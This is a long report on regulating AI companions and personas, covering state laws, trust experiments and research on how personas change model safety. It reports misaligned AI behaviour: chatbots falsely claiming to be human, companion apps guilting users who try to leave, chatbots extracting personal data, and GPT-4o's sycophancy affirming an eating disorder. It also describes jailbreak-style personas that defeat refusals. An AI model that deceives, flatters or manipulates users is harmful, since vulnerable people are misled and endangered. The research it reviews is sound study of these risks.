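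Knowing that they are talking to an AI affects people less consistently in emotional conversations. In 2024, Yidan Yin and colleagues found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that labelling a reply as AI reduced the feeling. By contrast, in a 2018 study by Annabell Ho and colleagues, 98 participants talked to a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a person, though a person was always replying. Talking about their feelings helped participants equally in both cases. People can evidently benefit emotionally from talking to what they believe is a machine, and they can presumably become attached to one too.

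None of these experiments tested a reminder every three hours on people who had used a companion for months. Such people normally know it is an AI, so they learn nothing new from the reminder. Ambrose expects users to ignore the notices as they ignore cookie banners, and the Commission's guidelines warn of the same "banner blindness".

Reminders might also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that being told again that their only confidant is not a person could deepen isolated users' distress. Their argument rests on what is known about attachment to chatbots, and no trial has yet shown how often this happens. Scheduled reminders appear regardless of what the user has just written, so a simple precaution would be to let a referral to human help replace the reminder when a user is in crisis.

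### When a character says it is human

A truthful answer to a direct question is easier to justify than a timed reminder, because the user has asked for the information. Some companions don't answer truthfully. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, published replies from several services in November 2026. On 2 November a Character.AI persona said she was human and added that time travel could make one feel otherworldly. On 7 November the site's Oscar Wilde character replied, "I am quite human, I assure you."

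Phillips quotes too few conversations to show how common such answers are. These two characters were also playing a part, and few users will believe they are talking to a writer who died in 1900. A chatbot on another service, Nastia, is harder to excuse because it described itself as "fully flesh and blood" and showed no sign of playing a historical figure. Pi, a more conventional assistant, said it was an AI, so a truthful answer is technically possible.

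The laws would treat these replies differently. California's test probably excuses the Wilde reply but might not excuse the Nastia chatbot's. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Connecticut and Washington require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when someone asks directly. A company could comply without ruining a story if the character replied in role while the app displayed a plain disclosure beside the reply.

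### The dispute over state laws

JCOTS counted 16 states that had enacted chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. The American Action Forum worries that a patchwork of rules will raise costs and fragment the market. Ambrose adds that companies may focus on complying with inconsistent definitions instead of protecting children.

Differences between state laws on reminders cause little trouble, because a company can follow the strictest timetable everywhere. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* suggests using Washington's hourly reminders for minors as a national baseline. Differences in definitions cause more trouble. Meta may need two legal analyses of Muse, because California's and New York's laws probably classify it differently.

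Congress could end the patchwork by passing a federal law that overrides, or pre-empts, state laws. It dropped a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill in 2025. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a newer proposal from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the proposal concerns state laws on AI development, so it might leave many rules on finished chatbots in place. The SAFE BOTs Act, a House bill on children's chatbots, would more directly block state laws on the matters it covers.

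President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with a December 2025 executive order that exempted child safety. JCOTS thinks this led several states to focus on minors, so a federal effort to reduce regulation may have shaped the chatbot laws more than it prevented them. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute, although the federal government can sue states or threaten their funding.

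State laws that differ can also produce evidence. The laws in neighbouring Oregon and Washington both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Teenagers will see reminders every three hours in Oregon and every hour in Washington. Researchers could compare the two states, unless companies apply Washington's hourly reminders everywhere.

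### When choice protects very little

Critics reply that choice is a poor safeguard for children, people in crisis or anyone who can't see the risk. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* argues that technology is more powerful than personal responsibility and that only binding rules will change the industry. JCOTS adds that with parental controls, parents have to manage different settings across many products.

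JCOTS cites a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in only 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. The researchers chose people who had already suffered harm, so the figures don't apply to ordinary users. In a separate six-month study, participants often began with practical tasks and drifted into more intimate conversation. Someone who opens an app to plan meals hasn't chosen a relationship with a chatbot and has no obvious moment to refuse one.

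Supporters of narrower rules can answer part of this objection, because they already favour crisis referrals and would let parents decide for children. Referrals are a good answer for a crisis, which a chatbot can often detect, and parental control is a reasonable one for a child whose parents are paying attention. Both work badly for an adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months, because no single message triggers a safeguard and nobody else is watching.

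### Virginia's middle course

JCOTS proposes to regulate design features and defaults instead of content. The standard version of every chatbot would limit sycophancy, avoid imitating human feelings and exclude romantic conversation. Adults could create an account to remove these restrictions. Minors' accounts would start with romantic and other intimate features turned off, and parents could adjust the settings.

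All users would get a break reminder every two hours, a summary of their use after each session and an easy way to leave. A chatbot could be exempt if it had demonstrated safeguards or structural limits, such as keeping no memory between conversations. The exemption would not depend on marketing, which avoids the argument over whether Muse is a companion.

Defaults can change behaviour while preserving choice. In a 2001 American study of pension plans, participation among new employees was 86% when their company enrolled them automatically and 49% among comparable employees who had to sign up. But the employees who didn't sign up were mostly putting off paperwork. A lonely person who wants a romantic companion has a strong reason to change the setting, so the default may work best for people at low risk and for those, like the meal planner, who never meant to start a relationship.

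The line between design and content is also less clear than the proposal suggests. JCOTS would have the default model avoid personal pronouns, so Muse might have to write "Reorder the dog food?" instead of "Shall I reorder the dog food?" Because this rule governs wording, a company could challenge it as a restriction on speech. A rule requiring an easy exit is easier to defend in court and takes nothing useful away from the user.

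JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence that these features cause harm across the population. It would legislate anyway, because waiting for proof about social media delayed action for years. It would then review the collected data after one year. Ambrose would do more of the research first. The Virginia plan has the advantage of requiring companies to supply some of the missing data, including risk assessments and incident reports.

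## Do faces, voices and personalities change how far people trust an assistant?

Much of the dispute over persona rules depends on how human-like design affects users, which researchers can test. Experiments published since 2025 show that a warmer, more human style makes people engage more with a chatbot and become somewhat more attached to it. They give much less support to the common belief that this style also makes the chatbot seem more competent. None of the main experiments involved an agent that could spend its user's money.

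### Trust, disclosure and attachment

A person can trust a product's competence, confide in it or grow attached to it without doing the other two. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that half of British people aged 18 to 24 were comfortable discussing their mental health with a confidential AI companion. Only one in four trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit".

| Effect | What researchers ask | What they can observe |
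|---|---|---|
| Trust in competence | How reliable or capable the product seems | Which accounts people connect; how often they accept right and wrong answers |
| Disclosure | How comfortable people feel sharing personal information | The personal details in their messages |
| Attachment | How sad they feel when conversations end; whether they feel they need the chatbot | Whether they come back, or take the time to say goodbye |

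Most studies measure trust with questionnaires. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), for example, participants rated a chatbot's warmth, competence and trustworthiness on seven-point scales after every two exchanges. These ratings can show that trust increased, but not whether the increase was justified.

Suppose an agent asks two people to approve 100 purchases each, and ten of the purchases contain a mistake. Both people approve the 90 correct purchases, but one also approves eight of the mistaken ones and the other approves only two. They might give the agent the same high rating, but the first person's trust exceeds the agent's performance, while the second person's roughly matches it. A persona that raises trust does harm when it makes people miss more of the mistakes. Raising trust is not always harmful, because someone who won't let an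 agent place a $10 order with a single-use card number may trust it too little.

### Seeming human and seeming competent

The largest international experiment found that human-like design had no general effect on trust. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each person chatted for at least four minutes with one of four versions of a chatbot, mostly about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a first name, a human emoji, an informal style and a varying response speed, and it asked warm follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

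Participants then played a trust game, in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, with real rewards at stake. The two extreme versions received almost the same amount, differing by 0.002 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out an effect as small as 0.2. The human-like version made people write more, by about 0.25 standard deviations, and they rated it 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale, but no more competent or intelligent.

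This is good evidence against a simple rule that human-like design creates trust. However, a trust game tests whether people expect fair treatment, not whether they expect an agent to order the right shoes. The Google researchers also warn that the result may not hold for voice, for medical or financial advice, or over longer periods. Effects also varied by country. The human-like design increased people's stated trust in Brazil, while a version with a human name and style but little warmth reduced it in Japan. These differences are suggestive at best, because only about 100 people tried each version in each country.

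An assistant's writing style may matter more than its face. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight combinations of human or machine photo, name and writing style on more than 1,200 participants. An agent that wrote like a person seemed 0.4 standard deviations more human than one that had a human photo and name but wrote like a machine. Muse's setting for communication style may therefore affect users more than its mascot, although the experiment used a photograph of a man called David, not a cartoon. Differences between the eight designs explained less than 2% of the variation in how human the agent seemed.

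*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that participants trusted automation more after using a chatbot that many of them described as warm and attentive, and it warns of misplaced trust. But the study compared the same people before and after, so their trust may have risen because the chatbot's answers were good rather than because it seemed warm.

Payments require more trust. Sataua cites a Vogue Business survey in which 72% of respondents would not share card details with an agent. Only 31% would let one do their shopping, even if it understood their taste and purchase history. *Fortune* first reported these figures three days after Muse's launch, so few respondents can have known Jolly. But Siri and Alexa had been familiar for a decade by then, and their friendly names and voices had evidently not persuaded most people to share card details with an agent. Survey answers are also an imperfect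 guide to what people do. Shopping soon became the most common use of Muse, though its early users were presumably more willing than most.

### Baby-like faces

Large eyes, round cheeks and a small chin make people feel protective towards babies, and designers have borrowed these features for cartoon characters and robots. bdnews24's *Cute AI mascots* (2026) describes a 2024 marketing study in which baby-like, whimsical AI agents inspired stronger attachment and seemed more trustworthy. The researchers recommended that companies use cuteness in their branding. Lidia Velkova, a consultant quoted by 何 (2026) in *Meta、OpenAI為AI助理添吉祥物 專家憂用戶信任度過高*, draws on similar research on robots but worries that a cute face will lead people to share more with a powerful system and question it less.

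A 2006 experiment by Aaron Powers and Sara Kiesler suggests how this might work. They had a robot give people health advice, and varied its voice and the proportions of its head. A short, baby-like chin made the robot seem more sociable, and people who thought it sociable were more inclined to follow its advice. A male voice made the robot seem knowledgeable, which had a similar effect. Liking a robot can therefore lead people to accept its advice even when they don't think it knows more.

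In 2021 Yao Song and colleagues found that people rated pictures of robot faces with large eyes and other baby-like features as more trustworthy. The same year Xingyang Lv and colleagues reported that customers were more tolerant of mistakes by a cute AI assistant. This tolerance could matter more for safety than the trust ratings, because customers who forgive a mistake may not report it, and developers rely on such reports to find faults.

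These findings cover only first impressions and stated intentions. People's reactions to a robot they meet once in a laboratory are also a poor guide to how far they would trust a mascot that has repeated a mistake, such as buying the wrong train ticket. People probably judge an agent more by its record as they gain experience of it, though these studies were too short to show how quickly.

### Text against two kinds of voice

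*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on voice, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also varied what people discussed, giving some a personal topic each day, giving others an impersonal one, and letting the rest talk about whatever they liked.

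Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life). After the researchers adjusted for how long people talked, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. The engaging voice had the larger effect on dependence, with a coefficient of −0.11 on a five-point scale. On the loneliness scale, which ran from 1 to 4, the coefficients were only −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one.

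On this evidence, a more human voice does not make people more dependent after adjusting for time spent. But people used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and those who spent longer with any version ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. If longer use causes some of that harm, a voice that leads people to talk for longer also does harm, and the adjustment for time leaves it out.

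Fang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether longer conversations make people lonelier. The researchers assigned the voices, but participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in loneliness across the whole sample over the four weeks could have been an effect of the season.

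Among heavy users, those who used the neutral voice had the worst results. They socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text. A law requiring every chatbot to sound neutral might therefore not help the people it was meant to protect.

### Warmth, attachment and wellbeing

A larger trial isolated warmth more precisely. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a text chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted its behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its replies. The vector controlled how strongly the chatbot acted as if it wanted a relationship, through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user.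 Scaling the numbers up strengthened this behaviour, and reversing their signs made the replies cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five strengths.

On scales from 0 to 100, participants felt more understood by the warm versions than by the cold ones (by 10.3 points) and sadder when conversations with them ended (by 6.0 points). They were also more likely to see the warm versions as a friend rather than a tool. They did not find the warm versions more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points), but they relied on them more, by 2.7 points on a measure that included acting on the chatbot's advice. If that result holds up, people may depend more on a warm agent without believing that it is better at its job.

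The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, as the novelty wore off. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same month, mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about the 23% of people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that warmth produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed to it. The pattern resembles early dependence, but it is not a clinical diagnosis.

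In this trial, a month with a warm chatbot had no measurable effect on emotional health on average (0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus about 0.05), though the average person became more attached. This average doesn't rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

Attachment peaked when warmth was set to half its maximum strength, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models and found that the typical 2025 release was already fairly close to that peak. Ordinary assistants may therefore produce much of this effect even without a mascot and even if their developers don't intend to sell companionship.

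### What people tell a chatbot

Human-like design has a limited effect on how much people disclose. Warmth raised Kirk and colleagues' measure of disclosure by 2.5 points, while discussing personal subjects instead of politics raised it by 6.7. The average disclosure score was already 68 out of 100, well above the scores for attachment. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people revealed more when typing than when talking to either of the assistant's voices, perhaps because others in the room can't overhear typing.

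People can be more willing to confide in an assistant that seems less human. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose personal information, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person did. A British survey by Uswitch, a price-comparison service, fits this result. It found that 17% of adults had told an AI something they had never told another person, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). Their reasons included privacy and the belief that a chatbot would not judge or gossip. They may be mistaken about the privacy, since the company running the chatbot can often read what they write.

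A persona can be designed to extract personal information. Xiao Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 502 people in which chatbots with hidden instructions to collect personal details obtained far more of them than ordinary chatbots did. The most effective ones offered sympathy and appeared to share something in return, and participants saw little risk in them. A company could put the same technique in an agent's system prompt without changing its face or voice. The technique matters less for an agent that has permission to read its owner's email, because that access can reveal more than months of conversation.

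### Whether companions reduce loneliness

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both children and adults in Britain turn to chatbots for companionship. Ofcom, the communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the past six months, and 9% of those users did so for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies the 81% to ages 11 to 17. It also reports that 64% of adults use chatbots and that 35% of the child users do so daily, though none of these figures measures harm.

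AI companions seem to relieve loneliness for a short time. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, a session with an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. The effect appeared each day for a week.

Longer trials are less encouraging. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games, and found no significant difference between the groups' social lives. A trial this small could miss a modest effect. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion, so companions are not inherently addictive. But the design of commercial apps may make them addictive. The same paper cites an audit in which five of six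 companion apps responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt, and these tactics kept people talking.

Human company may relieve loneliness better than a chatbot does. In a two-week experiment that Li and colleagues published in 2026, first-year university students either exchanged daily messages with a randomly chosen fellow student, did the same with a highly supportive chatbot, or wrote a short daily journal. The students with a human partner became less lonely, while those with the chatbot did no better than the journal group.

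The longest recent study was observational and followed users for a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who kept up intense or intimate use reported less time with others in person and slightly lower wellbeing. The researchers suggest that the chatbot displaces human company. But they measured both time with others and wellbeing at the second survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from friends and turned to the chatbot afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had also dropped out. The findings justify a year-long randomised trial, but they are a weak basis for estimating harm.

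### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 was something like an uncontrolled experiment on attachment. The company withdrew the model without warning when it released GPT-5 on 7 August. GPT-4o had been the main model for more than a year, and many users knew it for its warmth, which had turned into flattery for a few days that April. Some of them described losing it as losing a friend or a partner. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back for paying customers, and the company soon did.

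OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that share could have meant several hundred thousand people. Only paying customers could select the model by then, so its share among people who had a choice was higher.

GPT-4o had no face and no name beyond a version number. Users who grieved for it had become attached mainly to a way of writing, which fits the experiments on photos and text. A company can therefore, without trying to design a character, create a persona that people will miss.

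The protests don't show how common such attachment was, because the people who felt it most were the most likely to post. People also had other complaints. In an analysis of 1,482 social media posts, Huiqian Lai found that some users had built their work around GPT-4o and that many resented having no say. People may have similar complaints when an update takes away a word processor they like, but few ask for it back because they felt it understood them.

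Dots do the opposite of the experiment, keeping the character the same when the model changes. This might make a model change easier for users to cope with, or it might hide a change they would want to know about.

### A trial of Jolly and the dots characters

No experiment on Jolly or the dots characters appears to have been published by early December 2026. Comparing existing users wouldn't show how the characters affect trust, because people who give their dot a beret probably differ from people who don't, and may have been more trusting to begin with. Comparing products wouldn't show it either. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said in September that the new Siri was "not designed to be your friend", but Siri differs from Muse in much more than its manner.

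Meta or OpenAI could run a proper trial by assigning new users at random to an agent with a character or to the same agent without one. Half of each group would get a warm writing style and half a plain one, to separate the effect of the picture from that of the words. The model, tools and permission software would be identical throughout. The trial would record three things:

- **Permissions:** which accounts each person connects, and whether the agent may send messages or use a card.
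- **Errors noticed:** how many planted mistakes, such as a wrong size or an old delivery address, each person catches before approving a purchase. The software would cancel any mistaken order before money moved.
- **Correct requests refused:** how often people turn down a purchase that was right, because someone who refuses everything would also catch every mistake.

Participants would have to agree in advance to some deliberate errors. Spreading a few errors over three months would make people less likely to watch for them and would leave time to measure attachment.

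The trial could be small by these companies' standards. Suppose that 60% of people using an assistant without a character catch a given mistake. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 55% among people whose assistant has a character, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group. That is little more than 1% of Muse's average daily downloads over its first 40 days.

If people with Jolly connected more accounts and caught just as many mistakes, the mascot would mostly have reduced needless caution, though a successful attack could then reach more of their data. If they caught fewer mistakes, Jolly would be leading them to trust the agent more than they should, and a safety case for Muse would have to cover the mascot as well as the software.

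## Does changing the persona change how safely the model behaves?

A persona can affect the model as well as the user. The instructions or training that make an agent cheerful might also make it more likely to accept a bad idea or give a wrong answer. Experiments show that this can happen, though most used older or smaller models than those behind Muse and dots. Training for warmth made models less accurate and more likely to agree with users' mistakes, but it hardly affected whether they refused dangerous requests.

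### Four ways to give a model a persona

Some parts of a persona never reach the model. A cartoon face beside finished text or a synthetic voice that reads it aloud can't change the text. Developers can change how the model itself writes with any of four methods, but each may affect more than tone.

| Method | How it works | What it can change besides tone |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer describes the character in standing instructions | Refusals, and sometimes accuracy |
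| Examples in the conversation | The model reads sample replies and imitates them | Anything the samples get wrong, because the model may copy content as well as style |
| Further training | The developer adjusts the numbers inside the model, using replies in the desired style | Accuracy, agreement with users' mistakes, and behaviour under other personas |
| Adjustment of internal activity | Software shifts the model's calculations while it writes | Refusals and advice |

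A system prompt takes the least effort of these, and even a short description can have a large effect. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that telling a model to act as a "Safety Monitor" raised its refusal rate on one set of jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%. As the title indicates, expert personas also reduced accuracy.

The same character can be safe or unsafe depending on how the developer produces it. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) tested 24 personas on Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, producing them both by system prompt and by adjusting the model's internal activity. The safety ranking of the personas reversed between the two methods. The paper's explanation is that a prompt leaves the model's internal signal for refusing intact, while a direct adjustment can push the model away from it. A developer that changes its method therefore needs new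 tests, even if the character sounds the same.

Memory can add to the effect. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) examined two systems that store information from past conversations. Adding a fixed profile, such as the user's details or the agent's character traits, increased the success of harmful requests by about 7% compared with memory alone. The increase was largest for self-harm and medical advice, perhaps because the profile made a harmful request look like a personal need. Muse and dots both combine a persona with a memory of the user.

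Speaking to an assistant instead of typing may mean using a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) introduces voice models that listen and respond continuously and decide from moment to moment whether to speak. OpenAI made them the default for voice conversations in ChatGPT. Safety results for the model that answers typed questions don't automatically apply to the voice models, so OpenAI was right to publish a separate system card.

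### Training a model to be warm

The best evidence on further training comes from an Oxford study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the instructions, which asked for the voice of "someone's closest and most supportive friend". The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten replies, GPT-4o itself and four open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

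Each model answered the same questions before and after the warmth training. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test, and the training raised the rate on all four tests.

| Test | Subject | Increase in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
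| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down said the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the claim, while the warm one sympathised and agreed. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a more dangerous example. Most models will dismiss the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one may treat it as an interesting possibility.

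The researchers checked in several ways whether warmth itself was responsible. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The resulting changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so extra training alone doesn't explain the damage. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

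The warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer that checked only general ability and refusals would have concluded that the warm versions were safe.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested system prompts that asked for warmth, which is closer to what happens when a user changes a style setting. The effect was smaller and less consistent, but when the questions contained false beliefs, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

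These figures are not estimates for Muse or dots. The models date from 2024, their training was simpler than a large company's, and real users may seldom combine a sad remark, a false belief and a factual question. But the tests covered only questions with clear answers, and a warm model may do worse at personal advice, where flattery is harder to recognise. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, though nobody has yet shown how well that works.

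An approval request doesn't protect users when the agent agrees with their mistake. A user who is sure a worn keyboard is worth $300 will approve a listing at that price.

### Finding a trait inside the model

A developer may also be able to detect a change of character before it shows in a test. As a model writes, it represents its text as long lists of numbers called activations. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, including a researcher at Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, directions in these numbers that correspond to traits such as sycophancy.

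The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find one from a plain description of the trait. Software prompts the model to show the trait in one group of replies and to avoid it in another, then averages the activations in each group. The persona vector, *v*, is the difference between the averages:

*v* = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

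Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If sycophantic replies average (4, 1) and ordinary replies average (1, 1), the vector is the difference between them, (3, 0), so only the first number matters for this trait. A new reply at (3, 2) scores 3 along this direction, which is closer to the sycophantic average of 4 than to the ordinary average of 1.

Developers can use the vector to monitor a model or to steer it, as Kirk and colleagues did in their experiment on warmth. Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to detect changes in character caused by further training. But a vector measures only the trait it was built for, so a monitor for sycophancy could miss a persona that had become reckless with money.

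### Drift away from the assistant character

A model's default personality is itself a character it learned to play in training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly three open models stay in that character. They recorded each model's activations as it played 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for its normal replies. They called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Consultants and reviewers fall near the end closest to the model's normal replies, and ghosts and bards fall near the other end.

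The researchers ran 100 simulated conversations in each of four subject areas, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant character during coding and writing tasks. They drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, without anyone trying to manipulate them.

The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, and practical questions tended to bring the model back. This is somewhat reassuring for agents, which spend most of their time on practical tasks, but less so if the user of a shopping agent starts to confide in it.

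Drifting from the assistant persona does not always lead to harm. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from it, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. Across all roles, distance from the assistant persona correlated moderately with harmful answers to the next question (0.39 to 0.52). In one simulated conversation, a distressed user became attached to Llama 3.3 70B, and the model eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind when it should have recognised an emergency.

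Personas written to defeat safeguards had a much larger effect. When Lu and colleagues prompted the models to play characters likely to help with harmful requests, between 65% and 89% of the replies were harmful, compared with at most 4.5% without those prompts. The result shows that a trained refusal can depend on the character the model is playing, although a playful style setting is far milder than these personas.

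As a remedy, the researchers tried activation capping, which prevents the model from moving too far from the assistant. The formula is:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activations, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 5, the formula leaves a model at 7 unchanged and moves a model at 3 up to 5.

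Capping reduced harmful replies to the malicious personas by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. They also did not test frontier or reasoning models, and they simulated the users. The method is promising for companies that control their own models, but it could interfere with a character the user wants.

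### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally changed the personality of its main model, GPT-4o. The update made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one person who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

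OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. The company had tried to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. It added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that guide the model during reinforcement learning. People often like agreement, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

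The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were mainly about tone. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' doubts.

The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

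- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Most users therefore had the update for about four days, and the first recipients for about five. The quick reversal supports the developers' argument that central control lets them fix faults fast. But OpenAI reversed the update only after releasing it to all ChatGPT users, even though its own testers had noticed something wrong before the release.

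*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, consider blocking releases over personality or reliability problems, give testers' judgement more weight, and announce even small updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In October 2025 OpenAI published new safety tests for sensitive conversations, after working with more than 170 mental-health experts.

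*GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the ChatGPT models OpenAI released in August 2026, reports tests using long simulated conversations in which users try to draw out bad replies. On self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7% for the previous model. OpenAI released it anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. Those trials measured bad replies as well as how people used the product, so they were better evidence than the user approval of 2025. Even so, OpenAI again gave more weight to encouraging results from live use than to worse results from its other tests.

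### How one personality changed the others

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into the model's verbal habits and found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to Nerdy, an optional personality that the company had instructed, in a system prompt, to be a playful mentor. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins.

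During training, OpenAI had rewarded the model for writing in the Nerdy style, but only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The reward turned out to favour metaphors about creatures. As mentions of goblins became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI probably made this worse by reusing some of the model's answers as training examples.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI had to instruct the model not to mention them.

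Mentioning goblins is harmless, and nobody has shown that dangerous habits spread in the same way. But the case involves recent commercial models, and it shows that developers can't assume training one personality will leave the others unchanged. If the reward had favoured agreeing with users, people who had never chosen Nerdy might have received worse advice. Sycophancy would also have been much harder to notice than the goblin habit, which was easy to count because it consisted of a few unusual words.

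### What tests of the default persona leave out

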